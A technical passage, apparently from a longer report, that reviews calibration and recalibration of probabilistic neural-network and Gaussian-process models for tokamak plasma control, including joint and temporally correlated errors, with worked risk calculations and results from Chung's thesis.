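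Chung trained four networks on an artificial curve with known noise, each with a different proper score. Over five repetitions, the network trained on the Gaussian loss had the lowest calibration error, 0.029, compared with 0.039 to 0.050 for the others. But its typical error was about twice theirs, and its average σ was 1.75 when the true noise averaged 0.93. In the run that Chung plots, this network failed to fit part of the curve and compensated with a large σ there. Choosing by calibration error alone would have selected the worst of the four models. Small differences in this measure also mean little here, because the test had only 100 points and even the true distribution scored 0.019.

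### Why training can stop at an overconfident model

Some networks learn all the quantiles directly, taking the level p as an extra input and training on the pinball loss. Chung proves that for any model that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, there is another with a lower pinball loss at every level but a worse calibration error.

The proof changes only one prediction at each level. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outcomes lie below their predicted 90% quantiles, as they should, and one of the remaining 100 lies 0.10 above its quantile. The pinball loss for that outcome is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. Raising that prediction to equal the outcome reduces the loss to zero, but 901 outcomes then count as below their quantiles.

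The proof does not establish whether the new model is overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence is more likely in practice, because the training loss reaches zero when every quantile equals the recorded outcome, which gives the interval zero width. The variance of a Gaussian network can shrink toward zero for a similar reason.

Stopping training early, the standard defence, failed when Chung tested it on a housing dataset with added noise of a known size. The pinball loss on test data kept falling while the calibration error on the same data rose, and when training stopped, the intervals were too narrow for the true noise. Penalties that keep a network smooth did not solve the problem either. Chung tried three kinds on eight benchmark datasets, and even the best one made calibration worse on five.

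Chung proposes two other training objectives. The first, the combined calibration loss, has two terms, and the engineer chooses the balance between them. One term is zero when the right fraction of outcomes lies below each quantile. The other penalises width only where the intervals contain more outcomes than they should. The second objective, the interval score, is a proper scoring rule that adds the width of an interval to a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

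Networks normally train on random batches, which encourage calibration only on average. Chung also used group batching, which sorts the data by one input, such as density, and forms some batches from neighbouring cases, so that the network has to be calibrated within each batch. With the pinball loss, group batching reduced the average calibration error on seven of the eight benchmarks.

The DIII-D test used 100,000 training points and 10,000 test points. The networks predicted how ten plasma quantities would change over the next 200 milliseconds, using 468 features that summarised the recent state and the power of eight heating beams. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, with the average width of the 95% intervals in brackets. Widths are in scaled units and can be compared only within a row.

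| Quantity | Pinball loss | Gaussian loss plus a calibration term | Interval score | Combined calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β_N | 3.1 (2.8) | 9.2 (5.5) | 5.1 (5.7) | 3.4 (3.3) |
| Density | 4.4 (7.2) | 8.4 (13.7) | 2.9 (13.3) | 4.1 (8.9) |
| Plasma current | 3.2 (2.4) | 13.5 (9.0) | 4.4 (5.4) | 2.3 (3.8) |
| Elongation | 4.4 (2.5) | 14.8 (9.0) | 4.2 (6.1) | 3.6 (3.4) |
| Plasma volume | 5.8 (0.9) | 16.9 (3.9) | 3.6 (2.0) | 2.8 (1.2) |
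| Average error, all ten quantities | 4.7 | 12.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The pinball loss gave the narrowest intervals for all ten quantities but was less well calibrated than the combined loss for eight of them, which fits Chung's account of training that favours sharpness too much. But for β_N, the pinball loss had the lowest error, although its lead over the combined loss was smaller than the variation between repetitions. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the combined loss for a controller that works against a pressure limit. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Chung used group batching with only the last two methods.

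The Gaussian network did worst on both measures. Chung suspects that plasma behaviour is too irregular for a normal distribution to describe. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because another Gaussian network in the same thesis, trained on other DIII-D data, predicted β_N with a calibration error of only 1.1 percentage points.

### Correcting a trained model

Recalibration leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its predictive distributions afterwards. The simplest method multiplies every σ by one number, s. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) recommends it for engineering because it is practical, with a separate s for each predicted quantity. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, found that a scaling method worked as well as much more complex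 ones. Choosing s to minimise the Gaussian loss on N held-back cases gives

s² = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ².

For Gaussian errors this agrees with the factor of 1.34 from the coverage count, apart from sampling noise. If a few errors are very large, it gives a higher factor than the coverage count does. Scaling can't correct a bias. If the model always predicts β_N 0.1 too low, the interval needs to move up by 0.1, but a larger σ only widens it on both sides.

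Kuleshov and colleagues correct the whole distribution with a monotone map, a curve that never decreases:

1. For each held-back case, record u = F(y), the probability that the model gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred.
2. For each level p, find the share of cases with u ≤ p. In a calibrated model the share equals p.
3. Fit a non-decreasing curve R(p) to these shares. Kuleshov and colleagues use isotonic regression, which assumes nothing else about the curve's shape.
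4. Replace every predicted probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

In the example with 780 hits, suppose the misses are split evenly between the two sides. Then 89% of outcomes lie below the model's 95% quantile, so R(0.95) = 0.89. To get a true 95% quantile, engineers find the level where R equals 0.95. That level is 98.6%, so the corrected quantile lies 2.21σ above the mean instead of 1.645σ. Scaling σ by 1.34 gives the same result because the errors are Gaussian. If all the misses had been on the high side, the map would have raised the upper end without moving the lower end down.

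Because the map is so flexible, it needs data at every quantile level. Only about ten of 1,000 held-back cases lie above a correct 99% quantile, so an operator who accepts a 1% risk depends on those ten.

Kuleshov and colleagues show that the method produces calibrated forecasts given enough independent cases from the same conditions. They advise fitting the map on data not used for training and checking the result on a third set. In tests on eight benchmark datasets, the method reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight and that of a Bayesian linear model on six. Malik and colleagues made recalibration a regular step in reinforcement learning. Whenever new data arrive, their algorithm splits them, retrains the dynamics model on one part and refits the map on the other. On a standard simulated running task, the algorithm matched the leading method with half the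 data.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model is tested on 900 routine cases and 100 cases near a limit. Its 90% intervals contain 846 of the routine outcomes (94%) and 54 of the near-limit outcomes (54%). The overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

If the errors in each group are Gaussian, the true spread near the limit is about 2.2 times the predicted spread, while the predicted spread for routine cases is slightly too wide. Checking intervals at other levels would show little of this, because across all 1,000 cases the 50% intervals would contain 53% of outcomes and the 99% intervals 97%. A scale factor fitted to the 90% intervals would be 1, which would leave the predicted spreads unchanged.

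Group calibration avoids this by requiring the right coverage within each chosen group S of inputs:

P(Y ≤ Q_p(X) | X in S) = p.

The strictest version treats every input as its own group, but no finite dataset can verify coverage for each one without further assumptions, because a plant almost never returns to exactly the same state. Engineers therefore have to choose groups that matter and contain enough cases. Even with the 100 cases near the limit, they can estimate the coverage there only to within about ten percentage points either way.

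A monotone map does little to improve calibration within groups, because it corrects a given probability in the same way whatever the state of the plant. Chung applied the method of Kuleshov and colleagues to networks trained on the interval score. The average calibration error fell on all eight benchmarks, but the intervals became wider on six, and calibration in the worst groups hardly improved on seven. Chung concludes that recalibration helps those who mainly want average calibration, but does not reliably bring predictions closer to the true distribution for each input.

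For this test, Chung drew 20 random groups of each size, as earlier researchers had, and recorded the worst error. But a random group of 100 from the example above would contain only about ten cases near the limit, so the average would still mostly hide their poor coverage. Random groups therefore cannot replace groups chosen with the plant's limits in mind.

Levi and colleagues group cases by the size of the predicted σ and compare σ with the actual errors in each group. They show that the average measure does not reliably distinguish informative error bars from uninformative ones. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) benchmarked many measures and found that the expected normalised calibration error, which summarises such a comparison as a relative gap, performed best. It also found that the measures often disagree, so a claim that recalibration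 worked can depend on the choice of measure. Grouping by σ would miss the problem in the example if the model gave routine and near-limit cases the same σ.

It is tempting to pick out the dangerous cases by their outcomes, for instance every case where β_N ended up above 2.9. This is misleading, since outcomes that turn out unusually high are more likely to lie above their predicted intervals, even when the model is perfect. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found a valid way to use outcomes. For a region from a to b, they take only the part of the predictive distribution that lies inside it:

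F_region(y) = (F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

They fit a separate monotone map to this part for each region, using the outcomes that fell there. Then they rescale the regions so that the average predicted probability of each one matches how often outcomes fall in it. In a test on electricity prices, this made predictions of negative prices much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy.

For a tokamak, one region could be β_N above 3.0. The predicted chance of crossing that limit would then be correct on average over the calibration data, but could still be too low in some states and too high in others. The method also needs enough recorded outcomes beyond the limit, which operators try hard to avoid. A controller has to act before it knows the outcome, so groups based on the present state or the forecast are closer to what it needs.

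### Predicting a rise or a fall

Operators often want to know whether a quantity is about to go up or down. A predictive distribution gives the probability that the next value will be at or below the present one. This probability is F_t(y_{t−1}), the predicted distribution for time t evaluated at the latest measurement. Chung calls a model parity calibrated if these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the quantity falls in 70% of the cases where the model gives a 70% chance of a fall.

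Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that a model gives the right probability of a quantity rising or falling at the next step. In Chung's example, a quantity alternates between negative and positive values, which together follow a standard normal distribution. A model that predicts that distribution at every step is perfectly calibrated. But the value after a positive one is always lower, and the model gives this fall a probability of anywhere from 50% to 100%.

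On real plasma data, too, a model with well-calibrated quantiles gave poorly calibrated probabilities of a rise or fall. Chung tested a recurrent Gaussian network that researchers had trained on 10,294 DIII-D shots and used to design control policies for the machine. On 900 other shots, the calibration error of its β_N quantiles was 0.011, which is excellent. The error of its rise-or-fall probabilities was 0.257, so on average they were about 26 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. Chung joined the shots end to end, and each has roughly 20 steps, so about one comparison in 20 spans two shots, which is too few to explain an error this large.

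The network's probabilities still contained useful information. It was right about the direction 77% of the time, and it generally gave higher probabilities to falls that happened more often. Chung could therefore correct them with Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability z using two fitted numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · log(z/(1 − z)) − b)).

Chung compared three ways of updating a and b as new measurements arrive. All three reduced the error to between 0.026 and 0.029, while the share of correct directions stayed between 76% and 77%.

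Better calibration did not always lead to better decisions. In a simulation that used forecasts of COVID-19 cases to choose pandemic restrictions, one of the three updating methods reduced the calibration error from 0.060 to 0.041 for predictions of whether cases would rise or fall. The total loss from the decisions still rose from 2,119 to 2,196, because the corrected probabilities were less sharp and less accurate.

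For β_N, the correction also applies to only one event, a rise in pressure. It makes the estimated chance of a rise more accurate but doesn't change the predicted size of the rise, so the estimated chance of crossing 3.0 also stays the same.

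## When errors in several plant variables are linked

Many limits depend on more than one quantity. Plasma pressure is the product of density and temperature, so a controller that limits pressure needs an estimate of how likely both are to be higher than predicted at the same time. Checking the density and temperature predictions separately doesn't test that estimate, because each check covers only a marginal distribution, the distribution of one quantity alone. A model can get every marginal distribution right and still be wrong about the joint distribution, which also describes how the errors are linked.

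### Right separately, wrong together

Chung, Char and Schneider (2024), in *Sampling-based Multi-dimensional Recalibration*, illustrate this with two variables that tend to rise together. The model in their example predicts that one is high when the other is low. Because it gives each variable the right mean and spread, it still passes a separate calibration check on each.

The size of the mistake depends on the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent errors. Suppose both errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and their true correlation is 0.8, but the model assumes −0.8. The smallest region that the model gives a 90% probability is then a narrow ellipse that slopes the wrong way and contains only 52% of the outcomes.

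A more common mistake is to assume no correlation, as a Gaussian network does when it outputs only a variance for each variable. An ensemble of such networks can capture some correlation if the members that predict a higher density also predict a higher temperature. But recalibration can remove it. Chung and colleagues note that engineers usually recalibrate each variable separately, as Malik and colleagues did, which makes the variables independent in the recalibrated samples.

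### When a link between errors raises the risk

Suppose two heat loads fall on the same cooling circuit, which fails if their sum crosses a limit. A model predicts each load with an error of standard deviation 1, and the operators accept a 1% risk of failure. The variance of the sum is

Var(A + B) = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρ σ_A σ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the model assumes independence, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the controller keeps a safety margin of 2.33 × 1.41 = 3.29. If the true correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is 1.90, so the margin covers only 1.73 standard deviations and the risk is 4.1%. The controller needed a margin of 4.41. With ten loads and the same correlation between each pair, the risk would be about 21%.

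The effect reverses if the plant fails when either load crosses its own limit. For independent errors, a margin of 2.57 on each load gives a total risk of 1%. With a correlation of 0.8, the two crossings often coincide, so the total risk falls to 0.8%. The table adds two more cases. The margins in every row give a 1% risk if the errors are independent.

| The plant fails if | Risk at a correlation of 0.8 | Risk at a correlation of −0.8 |
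|---|---|---|
| the sum of the loads is too high | 4.1% | almost 0 |
| one load exceeds the other by too much | almost 0 | 4.1% |
| either load crosses its own limit | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| both loads cross their own limits | 5.6% | almost 0 |

A tokamak's limits on pressure, density and vertical stability resemble the third row, since crossing any one of them can end the plasma. Assuming that errors are independent between these limits does little harm. However the errors are correlated, the chance of crossing at least one limit is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Operators can therefore give each limit a third of the allowed risk.

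Linked errors matter more when a limit depends on several predicted quantities. If density and temperature each have a 10% error, the pressure has an error of about 14% if the errors are independent and 19% if their correlation is 0.8. The true correlation could be negative, because a denser plasma tends to be colder at a given heating power. For the Greenwald fraction, the danger is that density is higher than predicted while current is lower.

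A model can avoid the problem by directly predicting the quantity that the limit applies to, as the DIII-D models do for β_N. This works only for limits that engineers know about when they train the model.

### Highest density regions

Engineers use quantiles to check calibration for a single quantity, but quantiles are not uniquely defined for several quantities together. Engineers can instead reduce each outcome to a single number and check the calibration of that number. Chung and colleagues use the predicted density f(y | x), which measures how plausible an outcome y is under the model, given the input x.

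The highest density region HDR_p(x) is the smallest region to which the model gives a probability of p. It contains every outcome whose predicted density is above some threshold. For a Gaussian with two variables the region is an ellipse, while for a distribution with two peaks it can consist of two separate pieces. A model is calibrated in this sense if

P(Y ∈ HDR_p(X)) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

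The joint calibration error is the average gap between p and the share of outcomes that fall inside the region. It can range from 0 to 0.5.

This check easily detects a correlation with the wrong sign, but it is much less sensitive to a correlation that the model leaves out. In the two-load example, the model that assumes independence has a circular 90% region that contains 88% of the outcomes and a circular 50% region that contains 58%, so its joint calibration error is only about 0.05. Yet its 90% interval for the sum of the loads contains just 78% of the actual sums. Engineers should therefore also check calibration for the combinations of variables that their limits depend on.

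Statisticians call a function that reduces an outcome to one number for this purpose a pre-rank function. The predicted density is one choice and the sum of the loads is another. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) uses principal component analysis to find suitable combinations of the variables. In the two-load example, this would pick out the sum, because the errors vary most in that direction. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) proposes a training penalty for poor calibration on whichever pre-rank functions the engineer selects. The penalty can also cover poor marginal calibration.

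### Recalibrating the joint distribution

The recalibration method of Chung and colleagues resembles the one for a single variable, but it works on predicted densities:

1. For each held-back case, draw many samples from the predictive distribution and compute the predicted density of each.
2. Compute the predicted density of the real outcome, and record the share u of samples whose density is no higher. A small u means that the model considered the outcome unlikely.
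3. Fit the curve R(p) to the shares of cases with u ≤ p, as for a single variable.
4. For a new input, draw samples again, sort them by density and divide them into bins of equal size.
5. Resample from the bins. The bin between levels p₁ and p₂ supplies a share R(p₂) − R(p₁) of the new sample.

For example, if 25% of the held-back outcomes were among the least likely 10% of samples, 25% of the new sample comes from that bin. Chung and colleagues prove that samples corrected with the exact curve R are calibrated for highest density regions.

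The method can't restore a missing correlation, because it changes only how often it draws samples from each level of density. In the two-load example, the model gives the same density to all points at the same distance from its mean. Resampling can move probability towards the mean or away from it, but the samples remain equally spread in every direction. Even with unlimited data, every highest density region would have the right coverage, but the standard deviation of the sum would remain 1.41 instead of the correct 1.90.

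Chung and colleagues therefore adjust the model's Gaussian before they recalibrate it. Using held-back data, they add the average error to the mean and multiply each variable's σ by a fitted factor. They then calculate the correlation matrix C of the errors and build a full covariance matrix,

Σ(x) = D(x) C D(x),

where D(x) has the adjusted standard deviations on its diagonal. In the two-load example, this step recovers the correlation of 0.8 and gives the sum its correct standard deviation.

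The adjustment uses the same correlations in every state of the plant. If two errors had a correlation of 0.8 during the flat top and −0.8 during the ramp-down, a dataset split evenly between the two phases would give a correlation near zero, which would be wrong for both. Chung and colleagues also caution that more complicated distributions may need a different adjustment.

The method was tested with and without the adjustment on five benchmark datasets. On the two datasets with 16 variables, the joint calibration error was 0.40 and 0.42 without the adjustment and 0.04 with it. The error before any recalibration was 0.48, close to the maximum, so nearly all real outcomes had densities at or beyond one end of the sampled range. Resampling can only reuse points the model has already drawn, which probably explains why it failed without the adjustment. On two smaller problems, however, the adjustment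 raised the error, from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.01 to 0.09.

### Tests on three DIII-D models

Chung and colleagues also tested the method on three models that researchers had used to design control policies for DIII-D. All three are recurrent networks that output a mean and a variance for each variable but no correlations. They predict β_N, density and internal inductance, which measures how strongly the plasma current is concentrated near the centre. Model 3 also predicts differential rotation. Models 1, 2 and 3 explain on average 63%, 57% and 40% of the variance in their outputs, though the figure for model 1 comes from smoothed data.

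The recalibration used 1,000 shots, and the tests used ten sets of 20 other shots. The table compares the original models with models recalibrated one variable at a time and with models recalibrated by the joint method, including the adjustment. The energy scores are as printed in Chung's thesis.

| Model | Measure | Original | Separate recalibration | Joint recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint calibration error | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
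| 1 | Average error of single variables | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Energy score | 2.48 | 2.48 | −3.73 |
| 2 | Joint calibration error | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Average error of single variables | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Energy score | 1.95 | 1.93 | −1.85 |
| 3 | Joint calibration error | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Average error of single variables | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Energy score | 4.79 | 5.03 | −5.01 |

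The original joint calibration errors were very large for models that had already helped to design control policies. The predicted means or spreads must have been badly wrong, because missing correlations can't be the main cause of errors this large. In a Gaussian model of three variables with correct marginal distributions, even perfectly correlated errors would produce a joint calibration error of only about 0.13. As with a single variable, the joint calibration error does not show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

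Joint recalibration reduced the joint error on all three models. It did much better than separate recalibration on model 2, clearly better on model 3 and hardly better on model 1. On model 2 it also reduced the average error of the single variables much more than separate recalibration did, so part of its advantage there came from better means and spreads. Chung and colleagues did not test the fusion models without the adjustment, so it is unknown how much the added correlations contributed. Even the best result, 0.05, is about the same as the two-load model's score with its correlation missing entirely.

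The energy score is a proper scoring rule for several variables at once:

ES = E‖Ŷ − y‖^β − ½ E‖Ŷ − Ŷ′‖^β.

Here y is the real outcome, Ŷ and Ŷ′ are independent samples from the model, and ‖·‖ is the distance between two points. The exponent β lies between 0 and 2, and Chung and colleagues used 1.7. Lower scores are better. The score falls as the samples get closer to the outcome, and the second term lowers it as the samples spread out.

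Chung and colleagues report that joint recalibration gave the best energy score on all three fusion models, but the published scores are not evidence of an improvement or of a deterioration, since either the calculation or the printed definition must contain a mistake. The thesis table seems to show an improvement, with large drops to negative values. However, the score as defined can't be negative, because its first term is always at least as large as its second. Sampling noise could push an estimate slightly below zero, but not to −5.01. The minus signs are missing in a text copy of the conference paper, which makes the score appear to get worse on models 1 and 3. The calibration errors were calculated separately, and they do support the claim that joint calibration improved.

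Even a correct energy score would have been only weakly sensitive to errors in the correlations. In the two-load example with β = 1, ignoring the correlation of 0.8 raises the expected score by only about 3%. The same error raises the expected Gaussian negative log-likelihood by 0.51, more than the 0.32 added by using a σ twice the true value.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether joint recalibration improves decisions, using a simulated grocery shop that stocked three products. Each missing item cost ten times as much as each surplus one. Over 77 days, the total loss was 917 with the original forecasts, 911 with separate recalibration and 865 with joint recalibration. Joint recalibration therefore cut the original loss by about 6%, but this gain may not come from the correlations between products. The costs add up across products, so apart from the shop's budget, the best stock of each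 product depends only on that product's own distribution.

### Latent recalibration

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, criticise the resampling method because it needs many samples for each prediction, produces duplicates and gives no formula for the corrected density. Their alternative applies to normalizing flows, which are networks that transform a vector z of independent standard Gaussian numbers into a predicted outcome and can also be run backwards. These networks can represent curved or two-peaked distributions, and correlations that change with the state of the plant.

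To check such a model, Dheur and Ben Taieb convert each real outcome in the held-back data back into its vector z and measure the vector's length. If the model is right, the lengths follow a known distribution. With two variables, 90% of the vectors should be shorter than 2.15. Suppose 90% are instead shorter than 3.0. Their method, latent recalibration, then stretches vectors of length 2.15 to a length of 3.0 and adjusts other lengths in the same way, without changing any vector's direction. The corrected model still has an explicit density.

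The method also has a guarantee for finite datasets. If the n held-back cases are independent and the fitted curve passes exactly through the data, the coverage at every level is within 1/(n + 1) of its target, averaged over possible calibration sets. Consecutive time steps from the same plasma shot are not independent, so the guarantee would not apply to them. Dheur and Ben Taieb also gave up the guarantee in their own tests, because they reused the validation data for recalibration to keep the comparison with the original models fair.

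They tested the method on 29 tabular datasets with 2 to 16 output variables. It consistently reduced the calibration error of the vector lengths, which had been as high as 0.3 on some datasets, and improved the negative log-likelihood on most. It also lowered the joint calibration error on most datasets, often by about as much as the resampling method did. Neither method changed the energy score significantly, which is another reason to doubt the large changes in Chung's table. The starting models were different, though, because flows can already represent correlations.

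Latent recalibration changes only the lengths of latent vectors, so it can't add a correlation that the flow failed to learn. If the flow modeled the two loads as independent, the corrected samples would still form a round cloud.

*Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that may be able to correct predictions for several linked variables together. For each past case, the method calculates the predicted probability that each variable would be at or below its real value. It keeps these probabilities together as a vector, which preserves information about which errors occurred at the same time, and uses local mappings to turn such vectors into corrected outcomes. However, a local correction needs enough similar past cases, and a plant has few of those near its limits.

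### An average without an error bar

Linked errors also matter when engineers average many predictions. In *Bayesian Active Learning of Ion Loss-Cone Boundaries in Tokamaks*, López, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied which ions escape from the edge of a simulated plasma and hit the wall. They fitted a separate statistical model at each of 3,500 starting positions, using at most 785 simulated ion paths for each. Each model estimated the fraction of ions lost, with an error bar.

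They then averaged the results over the 100 positions around the plasma at each depth, but gave no error bar for the average. If N estimates each have a standard deviation s and every pair has a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s² · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

If 100 estimates each have an error bar of s and their errors are independent, the error bar of their average is 0.1s. If the correlation ρ between each pair of errors is 0.5, it is 0.71s, about seven times as large. Separately fitted models provide s but not ρ. López and colleagues suspect that the correlations are mostly positive, because an ion that starts at one position passes close to other positions on its way around the plasma.

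Many positions in their results appear to share an error. At 881 positions none of the simulated ions escaped, yet the fitted models put the lost fraction at 1.5%. If that is an overestimate, as seems likely, it has the same sign at all of these positions and averaging will not reduce it.

A plasma model that predicted temperature separately at many points would have the same difficulty with the average temperature, although the study does not involve a dynamics model. López and colleagues suggest fitting one joint model across all the angles, or at least giving the positions at each depth a shared prior (common starting assumptions about how their loss fractions are related).

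## When errors persist from one time step to the next

Simulating five seconds of a plasma takes 200 steps, and most methods draw a new random error at each step. Some of these errors are positive and some negative, so they largely cancel. A learned model's real errors tend to keep the same sign for many steps, so they add up. The simulated trajectories therefore spread too little, even if the model is perfectly calibrated for a single step.

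### Why a model repeats its mistakes

Let T(x) be the true change in the plant over one step from input x, and μ(x) the change the model predicts. The model's error is T(x) − μ(x). A plasma and its actuator settings usually change little in 25 milliseconds, so consecutive inputs are close together. If T and μ are smooth, the errors at those inputs must be close too. A model that underestimates the effect of heating at one step will probably underestimate it at the next.

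*Correlated Trajectory Uncertainty for Adaptive Sequential Decision Making*, by Char, Chung and colleagues, makes this argument about the Gaussian networks used in most tokamak models. Chung's thesis gives the full version of their study. In a simplified fusion simulator, the correlation between one error and the next was 0.69, 0.70 and 0.85 for the three state variables. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, it was 0.93 to 0.96. For the angle of a thruster in another simulator, it was close to zero, so engineers have to measure the correlation for each variable.

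These simulators contain no randomness, so every error comes from the model. *Accounting for model error in ensemble variational data assimilation* (2026) warns against assuming that the spread of a model's predictions is calibrated in such cases.

Disturbances in the plant can persist as well. A heating beam that delivers 3% less power than requested will probably still do so 25 milliseconds later. *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* (2026) studies control under persistent noise that the controller has to infer from measurements.

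An ordinary calibration check can't show whether errors persist from one time step to the next, because it ignores their order. Engineers can instead divide each error by its predicted σ and calculate the correlation between consecutive scaled errors, or check the calibration of whole rollouts.

### Ten steps with the same error

Suppose x is a plant's deviation from its target. It shrinks by 5% at each step, and the model makes an error e at each step:

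x(k+1) = 0.95 x(k) + e(k).

There is no other noise, the deviation starts at zero, and each error has a standard deviation of 1. After ten steps the deviation is

x(10) = e(9) + 0.95 e(8) + 0.95² e(7) + … + 0.95⁹ e(0).

If the error is the same at every step, the deviation has a standard deviation equal to the sum of the weights, (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.05 = 8.0. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, √[(1 − 0.95²⁰)/(1 − 0.95²)] = 2.6.

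A controller that assumes independent errors and accepts a 1% risk keeps a safety margin of 2.33 × 2.57 = 6.0. If the error is constant, this margin covers only 0.74 standard deviations, and the plant crosses its limit 23% of the time. Keeping the risk at 1% would require a margin of 18.7.

The table also includes two cases between these extremes, with correlations close to those in the fusion simulator. Its values are calculated by assuming that the correlation is ρ between consecutive errors, ρ² between errors two steps apart, and so on.

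| Correlation between consecutive errors | Standard deviation after ten steps | Actual risk with a margin meant for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 6.4 | 17% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 23% |

The gap widens over longer horizons. In the long run, a constant error gives a standard deviation of 20, but a model that assumes independent errors predicts 3.2, and the risk rises to 35%.

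Chung's thesis contains a related result for errors that add up without the 5% decay. Over many steps, the standard deviation of their sum is √[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] times what it would be if the errors were independent. This factor is 2.3 to 3.5 for correlations ρ of 0.69 to 0.85. The derivation uses the model's errors along the true trajectory, so it does not account for real rollouts, where each error also moves the simulated plant to a state in which the next error may be different.

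A controller can learn to anticipate persistent errors, unlike fresh noise. If the plant keeps ending up slightly above the prediction, the controller can correct for that after a few measurements. The risks in the table therefore apply to a plan carried out for ten steps without such a correction.

### The independence assumption in Gaussian process prediction

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, so it specifies how errors at different states are correlated. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the usual prediction method discards these correlations.

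Let k be the kernel after the model has been fitted to data, and Q the variance of the noise in the plant. For a rollout through the states x₀, x₁ and so on, the covariance between the model's predictions at steps i and j should be

k(xᵢ, xⱼ), plus Q if i = j.

The usual method takes the mean and variance at the first state, draws or approximates the next state, and then repeats the process from there. This effectively sets every covariance between different steps to zero. When the plant has several state variables, the entry for each pair of steps is a small matrix, or block. The method keeps only the blocks on the diagonal, which makes the covariance matrix block-diagonal.

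In the ten-step example with a constant error, every entry of the correct matrix is 1. The block-diagonal version has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Hewing and colleagues added some noise to the same equation and compared an unknown constant offset with one that changes at random at every step. They represented the constant offset with a Gaussian process whose length scale of 10 makes its functions nearly flat, and the changing offset with one whose length scale is 0.1. Both processes have the same mean and variance at any single input, so the usual method predicts the same spread for both. But in 20,000 simulated trajectories, the constant offset produced a much wider spread. The same happened when the factor 0.95 was uncertain instead of the offset.

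The assumption that errors are independent from one time step to the next remains common. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, warns that it can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate, but reports that step-by-step prediction is still the main choice for controllers. With step-by-step prediction, one model serves every horizon and is easier to train. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), on batch processes, also passes a normal distribution from step to step because this is efficient, and it treats the state variables as independent of each other.

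Engineers can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each horizon, so that no prediction is fed back in. Chung's networks for predicting plasma changes over the next 200 milliseconds worked this way, covering eight 25-millisecond steps at once. But predictions further ahead depend on more planned actions and are harder to learn.

### Sampling trajectories or functions

Hewing and colleagues describe three methods that keep the links between steps. The first, trajectory sampling, is exact:

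1. Draw the next state from the Gaussian process's prediction at the current state.
2. Add this invented transition to the data, as if the plant had really made it.
3. Predict again from the new state, using the enlarged dataset, and draw the following state.
4. Continue to the end of the horizon, then delete the invented data and start another trajectory.

If the model draws an unusually large increase at one step, adding that draw to the dataset makes a large increase at similar states more likely. This part of the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps, so extending a rollout from 10 steps to 200 multiplies it by about 8,000.

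Function sampling is cheaper. It approximates the Gaussian process as a weighted sum of m fixed functions,

f(x) ≈ θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₘφₘ(x),

often cosines with random frequencies. Drawing the weights θ once gives a complete function, which then serves as the plant for an entire rollout. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Ten cosines were enough for results almost indistinguishable from exact sampling in these simple examples, but complex applications typically need hundreds or thousands. The result is only as good as the approximation, and suitable functions can be hard to find for some kernels.

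Sampling requires many rollouts, which may take too long for a controller planning in real time. The third method therefore calculates a single normal distribution for the whole trajectory. It linearizes the model around the mean prediction at each step and includes the covariances between all the steps. This worked almost perfectly for the uncertain offset but failed for the uncertain factor, because the method evaluates uncertainty only along the mean trajectory. An error in a factor that multiplies x has no effect at x = 0, so the calculated uncertainty disappeared as the mean approached zero, although individual trajectories were still some distance from zero.

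| Method | How the cost grows with the number of steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usual step-by-step prediction | In proportion | Treats errors at different steps as independent |
| Trajectory sampling | With the cube | Too slow for long rollouts |
| Function sampling | In proportion | Needs a good approximation of the Gaussian process |
| Linearised trajectory | With the square | Can fail when uncertainty varies with the state |

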